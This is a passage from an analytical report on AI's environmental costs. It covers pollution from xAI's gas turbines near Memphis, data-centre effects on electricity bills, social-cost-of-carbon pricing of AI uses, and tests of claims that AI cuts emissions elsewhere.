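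The researchers emphasised the peaks because high concentrations do more harm. But the 79% figure comes from comparing the highest hourly readings, so a few unusual hours could change it a lot. They also warned that road traffic and a nearby power station, which had been running more, may have contributed.

A University of Memphis team reported more reassuring results in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. In their computer model, nitrogen dioxide stayed well below national limits, and fine particles rose by about 1% from a level that already exceeded the limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of measurements in June 2025 roughly matched the model.

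The model relied on the company's reported emissions, and the nearest neighbourhoods have no permanent monitors. The two studies could both be right, since a small average rise can include short, sharp peaks that two days of measurements would probably miss. Neither study measured how many people the turbines made ill.

Hundreds of residents attended a public hearing in April 2025. Memphis's mayor had said only 15 of the turbines were in use, but thermal images taken by environmental groups showed heat from 33. According to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, county officials maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit, although longstanding federal policy requires one. In July the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Its air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one, rejecting an appeal by the civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group, the Tri-State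 Defender reported.

xAI replied that its pollution controls would make the site the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country". It later told the television station WREG that it had shut down all the temporary turbines there and had complied with every applicable law.

By then xAI had begun again on a larger scale in Southaven, where Mississippi let mobile generators run for up to a year without an air permit. The public radio station WPLN calculated from the company's own data that 59 turbines there would emit about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. Neighbours have also filed a class action over the noise, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes a family who don't believe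 they could afford to move, though the children say the noise keeps them awake.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, seeking pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI argues that the state regulator told it the turbines were exempt. The Justice Department sided with the company, and a Pentagon official testified that Grok, xAI's chatbot, is one of only four leading proprietary models that can support national-security work.

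On 30 October the judge refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines don't count as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has not yet decided on penalties.

xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines from Southaven by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. Gas will keep burning there, however. In November a state board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The NAACP had objected that the permit didn't require xAI to pay for emission cuts by other local polluters, although the area already fails federal smog standards.

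### Why new demand can lower or raise electricity bills

People who live far from any turbine may still pay for data centres through their electricity bills, though the evidence on prices seems contradictory. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that average prices, after inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024.

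PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. In January 2026, the market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $23.1 billion to data centres, about half the total cost of three auctions covering mid-2025 to mid-2028.

Both findings can be true because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and power stations and sells 20 TWh, which comes to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 TWh and the grid has capacity to spare, the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 4.5 cents. If the utility must spend another $300 million a year to serve the data centre, it rises to 5.9 cents.

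PJM has little spare generating capacity, and its auction pays every winning power station the same price, including old ones that paid off their construction costs long ago. A modest rise in expected demand can therefore raise the price paid to all of them. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to about $270 for the next year and more than $325 for each of the two years after that.

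The Berkeley data end in 2024, before those higher prices reached customers. Part of the correlation they show may exist because cheap electricity attracts large users. The average price across all customers can also fall without helping households. If households buy 10 TWh at 16 cents per kWh and a data centre then buys 5 TWh at 8 cents, the average price drops to 13.3 cents while household bills stay the same.

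The monitor's figure has a different weakness, because it compares the auctions with hypothetical ones without data centres and includes centres that are planned or unfinished. If some of those never open, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

### Do the people who bear the costs also benefit?

A household in PJM's territory pays the higher price whether or not anyone in it uses AI. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) raised a broader version of this objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, threatened by rising seas, or in flooded parts of Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for their languages.

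The point about language has weakened since 2021 because current chatbots handle far more languages and many people use them for free. But where companies burn gas beside people's homes, the point about who bears the harm has become stronger. Schön and colleagues conclude that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few well-resourced organisations get the benefits. Their report rests on a literature review and six interviews, so it is better evidence of how this happens than of how common it is.

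One example is the Memphis neighborhood of Boxtown, which began as a community of freed slaves and was later surrounded by heavy industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of Colossus 2 are Black. (That figure excludes the Mississippi side, where the turbines stand.) Some residents surely use chatbots, but they breathe the turbines' exhaust and get no more from Grok than a user in Oslo who doesn't.

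Supporters reply that the project compensates the city. Officials expected Colossus 1 to bring Memphis at least $25 million a year in property taxes. The mayor proposed spending a quarter of xAI's property taxes within five miles of its sites, and the company promised to renovate four schools. This is a substantial benefit for a poor city with a shrinking population, and some Boxtown residents welcomed it.

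Money can make up for a higher electricity bill or a fall in house prices, but it compensates poorly for asthma, especially if nobody asked the people affected. Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown in the state legislature, told TIME that no amount of money could persuade him to accept the pollution, and that his constituents should not have to put up with it to get their potholes filled. Jobs are weaker compensation, since a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Memphis also has reason to distrust promises of jobs. The factory that xAI took over had received $188 million in subsidies, and its previous owner announced its closure after six years.

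The arrangement is even worse for Southaven, Mississippi, because the turbines run there while the computers and the taxes on them are in Tennessee. *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2026) cites a study that put the health damage from the permanent turbines at tens of millions of dollars a year. The centre represents the NAACP in court, so the figure needs independent checking, but it suggests that fair compensation would be expensive.

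Others reply that the remedy is better siting rules, since chatbots can run without unfiltered turbines near houses. This reply is better because it blames a particular power supply and the officials who allowed it, and gives nobody a reason to avoid chatbots in general. But the Memphis case also shows that rules need enforcement. Federal policy already required permits, and local officials exempted the turbines anyway. By the time a judge rejected the exemption in Southaven, the first turbines there had been running for more than a year.

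### What a per-query average leaves out

If the 59 turbines at Southaven emit 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the data centre gives 100 billion answers in that time, the average is 0.04 grams per answer. Doubling the number of answers without burning more gas would halve the average, but the neighbours would breathe just as much pollution. Spreading the turbines over fifty remote sites would not change the average, although far fewer people would live close enough to suffer from them.

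Much of this pollution may not appear in per-query figures, because xAI uses Colossus 2 to train Grok and most published estimates leave out training. Counting these local effects requires knowing, for each site, what fuel is burned there, where the water comes from, the peak pollutant concentrations in the nearest homes, and who pays for the new power lines.

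## Put a price on the emissions and compare it with the value of the use

A chat answer that causes 0.083 grams of emissions may save its reader ten minutes. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and economists usually use money. The social cost of carbon is their estimate, in dollars, of the damage that one more tonne of CO2 does over all the years it affects the climate. The best-known value is $190 per tonne, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

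### From a tonne of CO2 to $190

The EPA's calculation has four steps:

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300.
2. Run a climate model with and without some extra CO2, and record the difference in temperature and sea level.
3. Convert that difference into money for each future year, counting losses such as poorer harvests, deaths and flooded property. The EPA used three damage models and averaged their results.
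4. Discount the future losses, which means reducing them to their value today, and add them up.

Discounting matters so much because CO2 stays in the air for centuries. Economists often set the rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

```
discount rate = impatience + (income growth × how much less an extra
                              dollar matters to a richer person)
```

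If impatience is 0.2% a year, incomes grow by 1.5% and the last factor is 1.2, the rate is 0.2% + (1.2 × 1.5%) = 2%. The second term is reasonable because a dollar matters less to people who are richer than we are, though this argument weakens if climate change stops them becoming richer. The first term is harder to defend, since it gives people's welfare less weight just because they live later. The EPA took its starting rates from market interest rates and let them change over time.

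| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | EPA's cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 |
| 2% | $138 | $190 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 |
| 7% | $1 | Not used |

The same dispute explains an older gap between carbon price estimates. According to *The True Price of Carbon*, the economist William Nordhaus started from a discount rate of about 4.25% and arrived at roughly $40 a tonne, while Nicholas Stern discounted differently and arrived at more than $100.

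### Poor countries and catastrophes

The first Trump administration cut the official American figure from $42 a tonne to less than $5, according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. It counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. Such a figure leaves out the damage from a flood in Bangladesh, even if American emissions contributed to it.

Estimates that count damage worldwide can still give poor people little weight. A loss of $100 hurts someone living on $2,000 a year far more than someone living on $40,000. If the harm is proportional to the share of income lost, the poorer person suffers twenty times as much. The working group behind the first official American values left out studies that weighted losses in some countries more heavily than in others, so a lost dollar counted the same in every country.

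Catastrophes pose a different problem because they are unlikely but extremely costly. The EPA's figure accounts for the chance of severe warming and for people's aversion to risk. But it leaves out most damage from extreme weather and from tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly, so the EPA considers it a likely underestimate. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) analyzes CO2 emissions as an investor would analyze a risky asset and finds that the possibility of very high long-term damage justifies deep cuts soon.

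### No official American value today

The $190 figure no longer has any official role in US policy. In May 2025 the White House told federal agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a law plainly requires it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, expects such cases to be "few to none" and says the uncertainties, including those about future growth, technology and the discount rate, are too great. Clark also questions how far human emissions are changing the climate.

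The EPA soon followed this policy. Its proposal to repeal carbon limits for power plants put no money value on the extra climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 President Trump revoked the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which was the legal basis for regulating them (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The EPA completed the power-plant repeal by September, and the environmental group NRDC has sued to overturn it, according to NRDC staff (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026, *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*).

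The memo is right that the uncertainties are large, but they are a poor reason for leaving the damage out. An analysis that counts a regulation's costs in dollars but omits its climate benefit gives that benefit a value of zero. A US appeals court rejected that approach in 2008, ruling that the value of cutting carbon emissions is "certainly not zero". The change in policy removed the figure's official standing, but the research behind it has not changed.

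### Estimates above $1,000

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne. Most earlier studies compared a country's economy in hot and cool years, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3%. That method misses any harm that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead compared years in which the whole planet was unusually warm or cool, using data from 173 countries between 1960 and 2019. World output per person fell by up to 14% in the six years after a global temperature shock of 1°C. Only about half of that warming lasted, so they calculate that a permanent rise of 1°C would cut output by more than 20%.

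Bilal and Känzig attribute the difference to extreme weather. Global temperature, especially in the oceans, predicts droughts, storms and heavy rain much better than a single country's temperature does. These extremes account for about half of the estimated effect. When they ran their model on local temperatures instead, they got only $149 a tonne.

The estimate has a wide margin of error, from $399 to $2,015. All 173 countries share one global temperature record, so sixty years of data contain far fewer independent observations than the number of countries suggests. The result also implies that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it hadn't warmed since 1960, which is surprising though not impossible. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, place the study at the upper end of current estimates and object that a single global relationship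 doesn't show which regions and industries suffer. They also note that *Nature* retracted another prominent high estimate, partly because its global result was sensitive to a data error affecting Uzbekistan.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that past data can settle the question. They reran well-known studies and found that modest changes in method substantially altered the results, though they don't deny that carbon does harm. It therefore makes sense to calculate with $190 and then check whether $1,000 would change the decision.

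### Objections to pricing lives and ecosystems

*Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Shimberg, 2023) reports that the 2023 update raised the EPA's preferred value from $51 to $190 and was the first to include deaths from climate change. Economists usually price a death by asking what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

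People with less money can pay less, so this method can give a death in a poor country a lower price than one in a rich country. Common Dreams' *Is the life of a poor person worth less* makes the moral objection. Analysts could avoid this by valuing every life equally, which would raise the social cost of carbon, but they would still be treating a death as something that enough money elsewhere can make up for.

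Damage to ecosystems is also hard to price. A model can include an estimate of the income a coral reef provides from fishing and tourism, but people value reefs for other reasons too, and money can't replace an extinct species. Leaving the reef out of the model, though, means counting its loss as zero.

Governments can avoid pricing the damage by choosing a limit on warming and finding the carbon price that would meet it at the lowest cost. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (2021) calls this the shadow price. Unlike the social cost, it measures how scarce the remaining carbon budget is, not the damage from one more tonne. The price depends on the limit chosen, and few countries plan to do enough to meet the limit they have set.

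### Three uses at $190 and $1,000

The table puts a price on the emissions that earlier sections estimated for three uses: a median Gemini prompt, Hausfather's coding agents and the imaginary company in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

| Use | Emissions | Damage at $190 a tonne | Damage at $1,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat answer | 0.083 g | $0.000016 | $0.000083 |
| One heavy user's agents for a year | 370 kg (150 to 730) | $70 ($29 to $139) | $370 ($150 to $730) |
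| A company spending $100,000 a year | 3.2 to 5.4 tonnes | $600 to $1,000 | $3,200 to $5,400 |

Ten chat answers a day would cause about 6 cents of damage a year at $190 a tonne and 30 cents at $1,000. For the company, the damage is 0.6 to 1% of its AI spending at the lower price and 3 to 5% at the higher one. The lower estimate of its emissions includes a reduction for the provider's clean-energy contracts, so the upper estimate is the safer guide to the damage. If the company had only its bill to work from, it would estimate 13.4 tonnes of emissions, or about $2,500 of damage at $190 a tonne.

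Hausfather estimates in The Climate Brink that his AI agents' emissions equal about 2% of an average American's carbon footprint. His estimate and the figure for the chat answer cover only electricity, while the company's figure also includes training and hardware. Including these would raise the first two figures, but even a tenfold increase would leave the carbon cost of the chat answer far below a cent.

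The $190 figure is for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $210 for 2025, because each extra tonne does more harm as the planet warms. Using the 2025 value and adjusting for inflation would raise the results in the $190 column by about 40%. If the world's data centres emit about 175 million tonnes a year, those emissions cause $33 billion of damage at $190 a tonne and $175 billion at $1,000.

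### Kron's estimate of 40 cents

A much higher figure appeared in August 2026. Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, puts the cost of a query at around $0.40 and its emissions at around 10 grams. Dividing one by the other gives $40,000 a tonne, about 210 times the EPA's value. Kron's actual calculation uses $27,000 a tonne, and the headline rounds the emissions down and the cost up:

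```
30,000 tokens × 440 billion operations     = 13.2 million billion operations
× 1,000 g per billion billion operations   = 13.2 g
× $27,000 per tonne                        = $0.36
```

The headline describes a "complex" request rather than an ordinary question. The 30,000 tokens are an assumption about what an agent uses to read a file and write a short piece of code. Kron cites an average chat response of only 261 tokens and also calculates a simple case of 1,000 tokens, which causes 0.44 grams of emissions and costs 1.2 cents.

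The number of operations is based on a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI has never confirmed. The 1,000 grams is near the top of a range of 386 to 1,101 that Kron takes from a study of Google's chips. Another study he cites found 60 to 214, which would reduce the emissions to less than 3 grams. Watershed's default factors give about 3.5 grams for 29,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens on a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. So 13.2 grams is probably high for the request he describes, but it isn't absurd for an agent, since Hausfather's average prompt caused about 50 grams.

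The damage value has a much greater effect. Kron takes it from Archer, Kite and Lusk (2020). *The ultimate cost of carbon* estimates the damage at about $100,000 per tonne of carbon, with a range of $10,000 to $750,000. A tonne of CO2 contains 0.27 tonnes of carbon, so Kron uses $27,000 per tonne of CO2. The paper assumes a farming society with fixed technology and a world economy that stays at $100 trillion a year, and adds up that society's climate losses over a million years without discounting.

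Nearly all of the result comes from the length of that period. If the $27,000 of damage were spread evenly over 200,000 years, it would come to 13.5 cents a year, and at a discount rate of 2% the whole stream would be worth less than $7 today. Archer and colleagues also divide total damage by all the carbon people emit, while the social cost of carbon measures the damage from one more tonne.

Archer and colleagues warn that the two measures are "not simply or directly comparable" and that their figure is unsuitable for choosing the best policy. They offer it as a first approximation of our responsibility to future generations. Someone who believes that harm in 100,000 years matters as much as harm today has a reason to take it seriously. But that person should also count the query's lasting benefits without discounting them, rather than compare 40 cents of undiscounted harm with only the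 ten minutes saved this afternoon.

At $190 a tonne, the emissions from Kron's complex request cost a quarter of a cent, and at $1,000 they cost 1.3 cents. Kron stresses the wide uncertainty and concludes that the emissions from an individual's AI use are still small compared with those from heating or commuting.

### What a use is worth

The simplest measure of a benefit is the price someone pays for it. A company that knowingly spends $100,000 on a model presumably expects at least that much in return. But the carbon damage should be compared with the benefit left after subtracting the other costs. If the service is worth $100,500 to the company, and the chips, power and labour used to provide it cost $100,000, the net gain is $500. Carbon damage of $1,000 would exceed that gain, even though the damage is only 1% of spending.

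Price doesn't measure the value of a use when the user pays nothing or the provider sells at a loss, so time saved is more useful in those cases. If someone's time is worth $30 an hour, a chat answer has to save them two thousandths of a second to make up for its climate damage, priced at $190 a tonne. Hausfather's agents would have to save him a little over two hours a year at that carbon price, or about twelve hours at $1,000 a tonne.

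These thresholds are low, but heavy use doesn't prove that anyone meets them. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. Treating every token as equally useful would overstate the benefit to novices, unless they gain in some other way, such as by learning.

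Some AI use, such as using tokens to climb a leaderboard, has no benefit that could justify its emissions. Kron reports that one Meta employee, at the top of an internal leaderboard for token use, used 281 billion tokens in a month, and argues that such totals bear no relation to real benefits. Kron's method puts the emissions at about 120 tonnes, or $23,000 of damage at $190 a tonne. Hausfather's lower rate, which allows for cached text, gives about 5 tonnes and $1,000.

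Automatic features can waste more in total, even though they waste almost nothing each time. A search engine that added an AI summary to a billion searches a day, at 0.083 grams each, would emit about 30,000 tonnes a year and cause $5.8 million of damage at $190 a tonne. If people read only a tenth of the summaries, the emissions come to 0.83 grams per summary read. An unwanted summary causes $0.000016 of damage and has no benefit, and a company can avoid that damage by letting people switch the feature off.

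### AI compared with human work

Tomlinson, Black and Patterson (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. The human figure is high because it counts a person's whole footprint, including food, housing and travel, for the time the work takes.

If a chatbot writes the page, the writer still eats and heats a home, so using AI doesn't avoid most of the emissions assigned to human writing. An average American emits about 18 tonnes a year, or roughly 2 kg an hour, so the share for 45 minutes of writing is 1.5 kg. Using AI can avoid only the emissions from running the writer's laptop, which at 50 watts are about 13 grams in that time.

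Even so, at 1 Wh per thousand tokens, generating a single 250-word page with the chatbot causes about 0.1 grams of emissions, a hundredth of the laptop's. But this reduces emissions only if the laptop is off for the time AI frees up. If the writer spends the same 45 minutes improving the draft, AI adds 0.1 grams, and it adds more if it leads people to produce pages they wouldn't otherwise have written.

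The result can be reversed for programming. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found higher emissions with AI than with manual coding on tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Contest problems are short and well defined, so this finding may not hold for software that takes a team months to build.

The choice of what to count can also reverse the result for a single task. Suppose an agent session uses 600 Wh, Hausfather's median, and replaces three hours of a programmer's work:

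| What the estimate counts | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Agent session | 205 g |
| Programmer's laptop for three hours | 51 g |
| Programmer's whole footprint for three hours | 6,200 g |

The agent emits four times as much as the laptop and one-thirtieth as much as the programmer. The laptop is the better comparison when deciding whether to use AI, because the programmer's other emissions continue with or without it. The programmer's whole footprint would matter only if AI changed how many people there are or how they live.

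### Losers, rights and other harms

A use can pass this test even if the people it harms get nothing. A company that gains $50,000 from AI and causes $1,000 of climate damage could compensate those people, many of them poor or not yet born, and still be better off, but nobody makes it do so.

Some people reject the comparison itself because they think people have a right not to be harmed for others' convenience. On this view, the harm should stop or its victims should be compensated, even if others gain more than the victims lose. For example, a person who breaks a neighbour's window to retrieve a valuable ring still owes the neighbour a window.

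The price also covers only greenhouse gases. It leaves out the smog from a turbine in Memphis and the effects of the AI's output, which would be the same if the data centre ran entirely on wind power. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may learn nothing, though the climate damage is a tiny fraction of a cent. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator may lose hundreds of dollars.

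## Test claims that AI reduces emissions elsewhere

AI's emissions would be easier to accept if AI prevented larger emissions elsewhere. In a letter titled *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, five Google executives (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) predict that AI's environmental benefits will "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop it responsibly.

Claims like this are about avoided emissions:

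```
avoided emissions = emissions that would have occurred without the AI
                    − emissions with it, including its own
```

A company can measure emissions only with the AI in use, so it has to estimate what they would have been without it. If that estimate is too high, almost any product can appear to reduce emissions.

### Five tests, tried on a solar map

Google has a tool that uses image recognition to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. In its 2025 environmental report, Google said the tool helped partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes emitted by running it. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi points out, based on the report's footnotes, that the 6 million tonnes is all the emissions the rooftop panels avoided.

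The baseline is wrong because many households would have bought panels without the map. If the map persuaded one buyer in fifty, it avoided 120,000 tonnes. That is still 120 times the tool's own emissions, so the tool may be well worth running.

The claim is stronger on adoption because the panels are already on roofs, whereas many larger claims add up what AI could save if whole industries used it. A full account would also subtract any rebound in energy use, for instance if people with solar panels run their air conditioning more.

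A reduction can also be counted more than once. The panel maker, the installer and the household could each claim the same 6 million tonnes as Google. Adding the four claims would give 24 million tonnes, four times what the panels avoided.

The last test is whether the same kind of AI produces both the emissions and the reductions. A program that maps roofs would work just as well if nobody had built Gemini, so the emissions it prevents are no reason to excuse Gemini's.

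### Forecasts of billions of tonnes

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035. That is about 4% of the world's 2024 emissions from burning fuel, and four times what the agency expects data centres to emit in its main scenario. The estimate applies savings from real cases to whole sectors, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. One example is software that cuts a building's energy use by around 10% by controlling heating and cooling better.

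This is an estimate of what is possible, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption. It warns that the effect could be marginal, and that rebound effects could cancel it if, for example, self-driving cars draw passengers away from public transport. In 2026 the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* still reported that the energy sector was not taking full advantage of AI, partly because it lacked skills and data.

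Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the agency's newer estimate that existing AI applications could save about 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035. But the agency's newer figures also suggest that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6%, according to the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*. The percentages may refer to different totals, but growth could clearly cancel much of the saving.

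*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much larger reduction, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to change | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18 to 50% of the market instead of 8 to 14% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
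| Cars and other light vehicles | More people share journeys, and electric cars get cheaper | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Food accounts for more than half of the highest total and nearly all of the difference between the highest and lowest totals. The highest total requires AI to help make alternative proteins that taste good and cost no more than meat, in every product category, within a decade.

To estimate adoption, Stern and colleagues rated each technology's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale. They then converted the ratings into market shares, using the growth curves of earlier technologies. AI's estimated effect depends on how much they judged it would improve the ratings. The power estimate also needs explaining, because better forecasts don't increase the amount of wind. If all the extra electricity came from reducing waste, solar and wind farms would have to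 be wasting at least a sixth of their potential output today.

Stern and colleagues leave out rebound, and their data are available only on request. Their study is useful for its stated aim of finding the size of the potential reduction, but it only weakly supports their conclusion that the savings "would more than offset" AI's emissions.

Companies have offered even less evidence for their claims. As recently as April 2025, Google told European policymakers that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof* (Taft, 2026) describes how Joshi traced the number through a paper by Google and the consultancy BCG to a 2021 BCG analysis, where BCG gave its "experience with clients" as the basis. Stern and colleagues criticise both this estimate and one of 1.5 to 4% by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, because companies that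 sell AI produced them without peer review or full disclosure of their methods.

Google's estimates for its own products are far smaller. It credits fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps with avoiding more than 3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and its traffic-light tool with avoiding 13,000. The Maps figure is about a thousandth of the 2.6 billion tonnes at the low end of the 5 to 10% claim.

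### A campaign's review of 154 claims

The campaign Beyond Fossil Fuels published Joshi's report in February 2026, and the nonprofits that commissioned it include Climate Action Against Disinformation. Joshi chose eight prominent sources: four from Microsoft, one from Google, two chapters of an IEA report, and the study by Stern and colleagues. From these he collected 154 written claims that AI cuts emissions and classified each by the kind of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited.

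Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, while 36% cited nothing. Most of the rest relied on corporate publications. Even in the IEA's report, the citation for the claim that AI could prevent up to half of the material waste in construction led to the website of a company that sells cost estimates.

Joshi classed 150 of the claims, or 97%, as about "traditional" AI, such as prediction and image recognition. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, were about consumer tools such as chatbots. He found no example of a chatbot producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

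The 97% depends partly on his categories. He counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. He also counted claims rather than tonnes, so a small saving in one factory counts as much as a change to a national grid. He concludes that the large forecasts are not well founded, but he did not examine the modelling behind them. He also misdescribes one of them. Stern and colleagues wrote that AI could close 36% of the gap between the expected emissions path and an ambitious one in three sectors, which he reports as a 36% cut in global emissions.

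These flaws don't undo Joshi's main point, which some researchers in the field share. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the nonprofit Climate Change AI, has written that the AI that helps the climate generally differs from the AI that uses a lot of energy, and that "we can have the former without the latter". Google's executives repeated their optimism two months after the review came out. The IEA responds to doubts about rebound by saying that the potential savings are far larger than the emissions from powering data centres. That may be true, but it doesn't address Joshi's complaint about the evidence.

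### Aircraft contrails, a case with measurements

Most contrails, the white trails behind aircraft, soon fade, but in cold, humid air some spread into thin clouds that trap heat. Contrails cause roughly a third of aviation's climate impact, according to Google's announcement *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026). Pilots can often avoid making them by flying a little higher or lower.

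Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested contrail avoidance on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025 (*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*). A machine-learning model trained on satellite images forecast where contrails would form. Every two to three weeks, the team randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group.

A flight was eligible if its forecast contrails would cause at least as much warming as 10 tonnes of CO2. For eligible flights in the treatment group, the planning software offered the dispatcher, who plans the flight, a route that avoided some of the contrails. Dispatchers could ignore the suggested route. After the trial, a program matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

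| Flights | Number | Share of distance with an observed contrail | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,172 | 5.9% | |
| All eligible flights in the treatment group | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% (2.1 to 20.3%) |
| Dispatcher chose the avoidance plan | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% (9.7 to 46.0%) |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% (47.1 to 75.3%) |

The reductions are adjusted for aircraft type. The 62% figure is the most quoted result, but the 112 flights were not a random sample. Dispatchers said they used the plans less when they were busy, and the storms that keep them busy may also affect contrails. Sankar and colleagues therefore used their forecast model to compare the routes flown with the ordinary plans for the same flights, and got a reduction of 49%.

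The 11.6% figure avoids that problem but looks too high. Dispatchers chose avoidance for only 15% of the eligible flights, and a 29.5% reduction on those would lower the total by about 4.5%. Judging by the table's figures, flights whose dispatchers ignored the plan also made slightly fewer contrails than the control group, probably because of chance or differences between routes. The confidence interval includes 4.5%, and it is probably too narrow because the team assigned whole routes for weeks at a time but analysed flights as if it had assigned each one separately.

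The effect on warming is less certain than the effect on contrails. Sankar and colleagues estimated a 69% reduction in warming for the 112 flights, using average warming for the season, latitude and time of day. In the journal's public review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), a referee called such results "more or less random" because the weather on the day matters most. The team replied in July 2026 that it had counted warming only where a satellite detected a contrail, and it added a second estimate of 83%, based on weather data for each contrail.

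Avoidance did not measurably change fuel use, though for the 112 flights the data can't rule out an increase of about 1%. The trial compared avoidance with no avoidance, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary weather forecast could have achieved without machine learning.

Adoption of contrail avoidance is still limited. American Airlines has not made it a routine part of flight planning, according to Newser's *American Airlines Now Using AI to Keep Climate Honest*. In September 2026, Armada and Vogler reported about 40% less contrail warming on more than 80 Cathay Pacific flights, but the figure is Google's own estimate and they mention no control group.

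By the trial's conversion, halving the contrail warming of one eligible flight would save at least 5 tonnes of CO2e, as much as the electricity emissions of about 60 million median Gemini prompts. This makes contrail avoidance a promising use of AI. The savings don't offset the emissions from prompts, because the forecasting model works without a chatbot.

### AI that helps produce oil and gas

AI can also raise emissions elsewhere. It already helps energy companies with exploration and production, according to the IEA (2025), which also lists analysing underground data and improving the operation of drilling rigs and refineries as uses of AI.

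How much extra oil this produces is uncertain, but even a small percentage increase would matter. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, and burning a barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2. If AI raised production by 1%, the extra oil would emit about 157 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all data centres do now. Some of it would replace oil from other wells. If half did, the net increase in emissions would be about 78 million tonnes a year.

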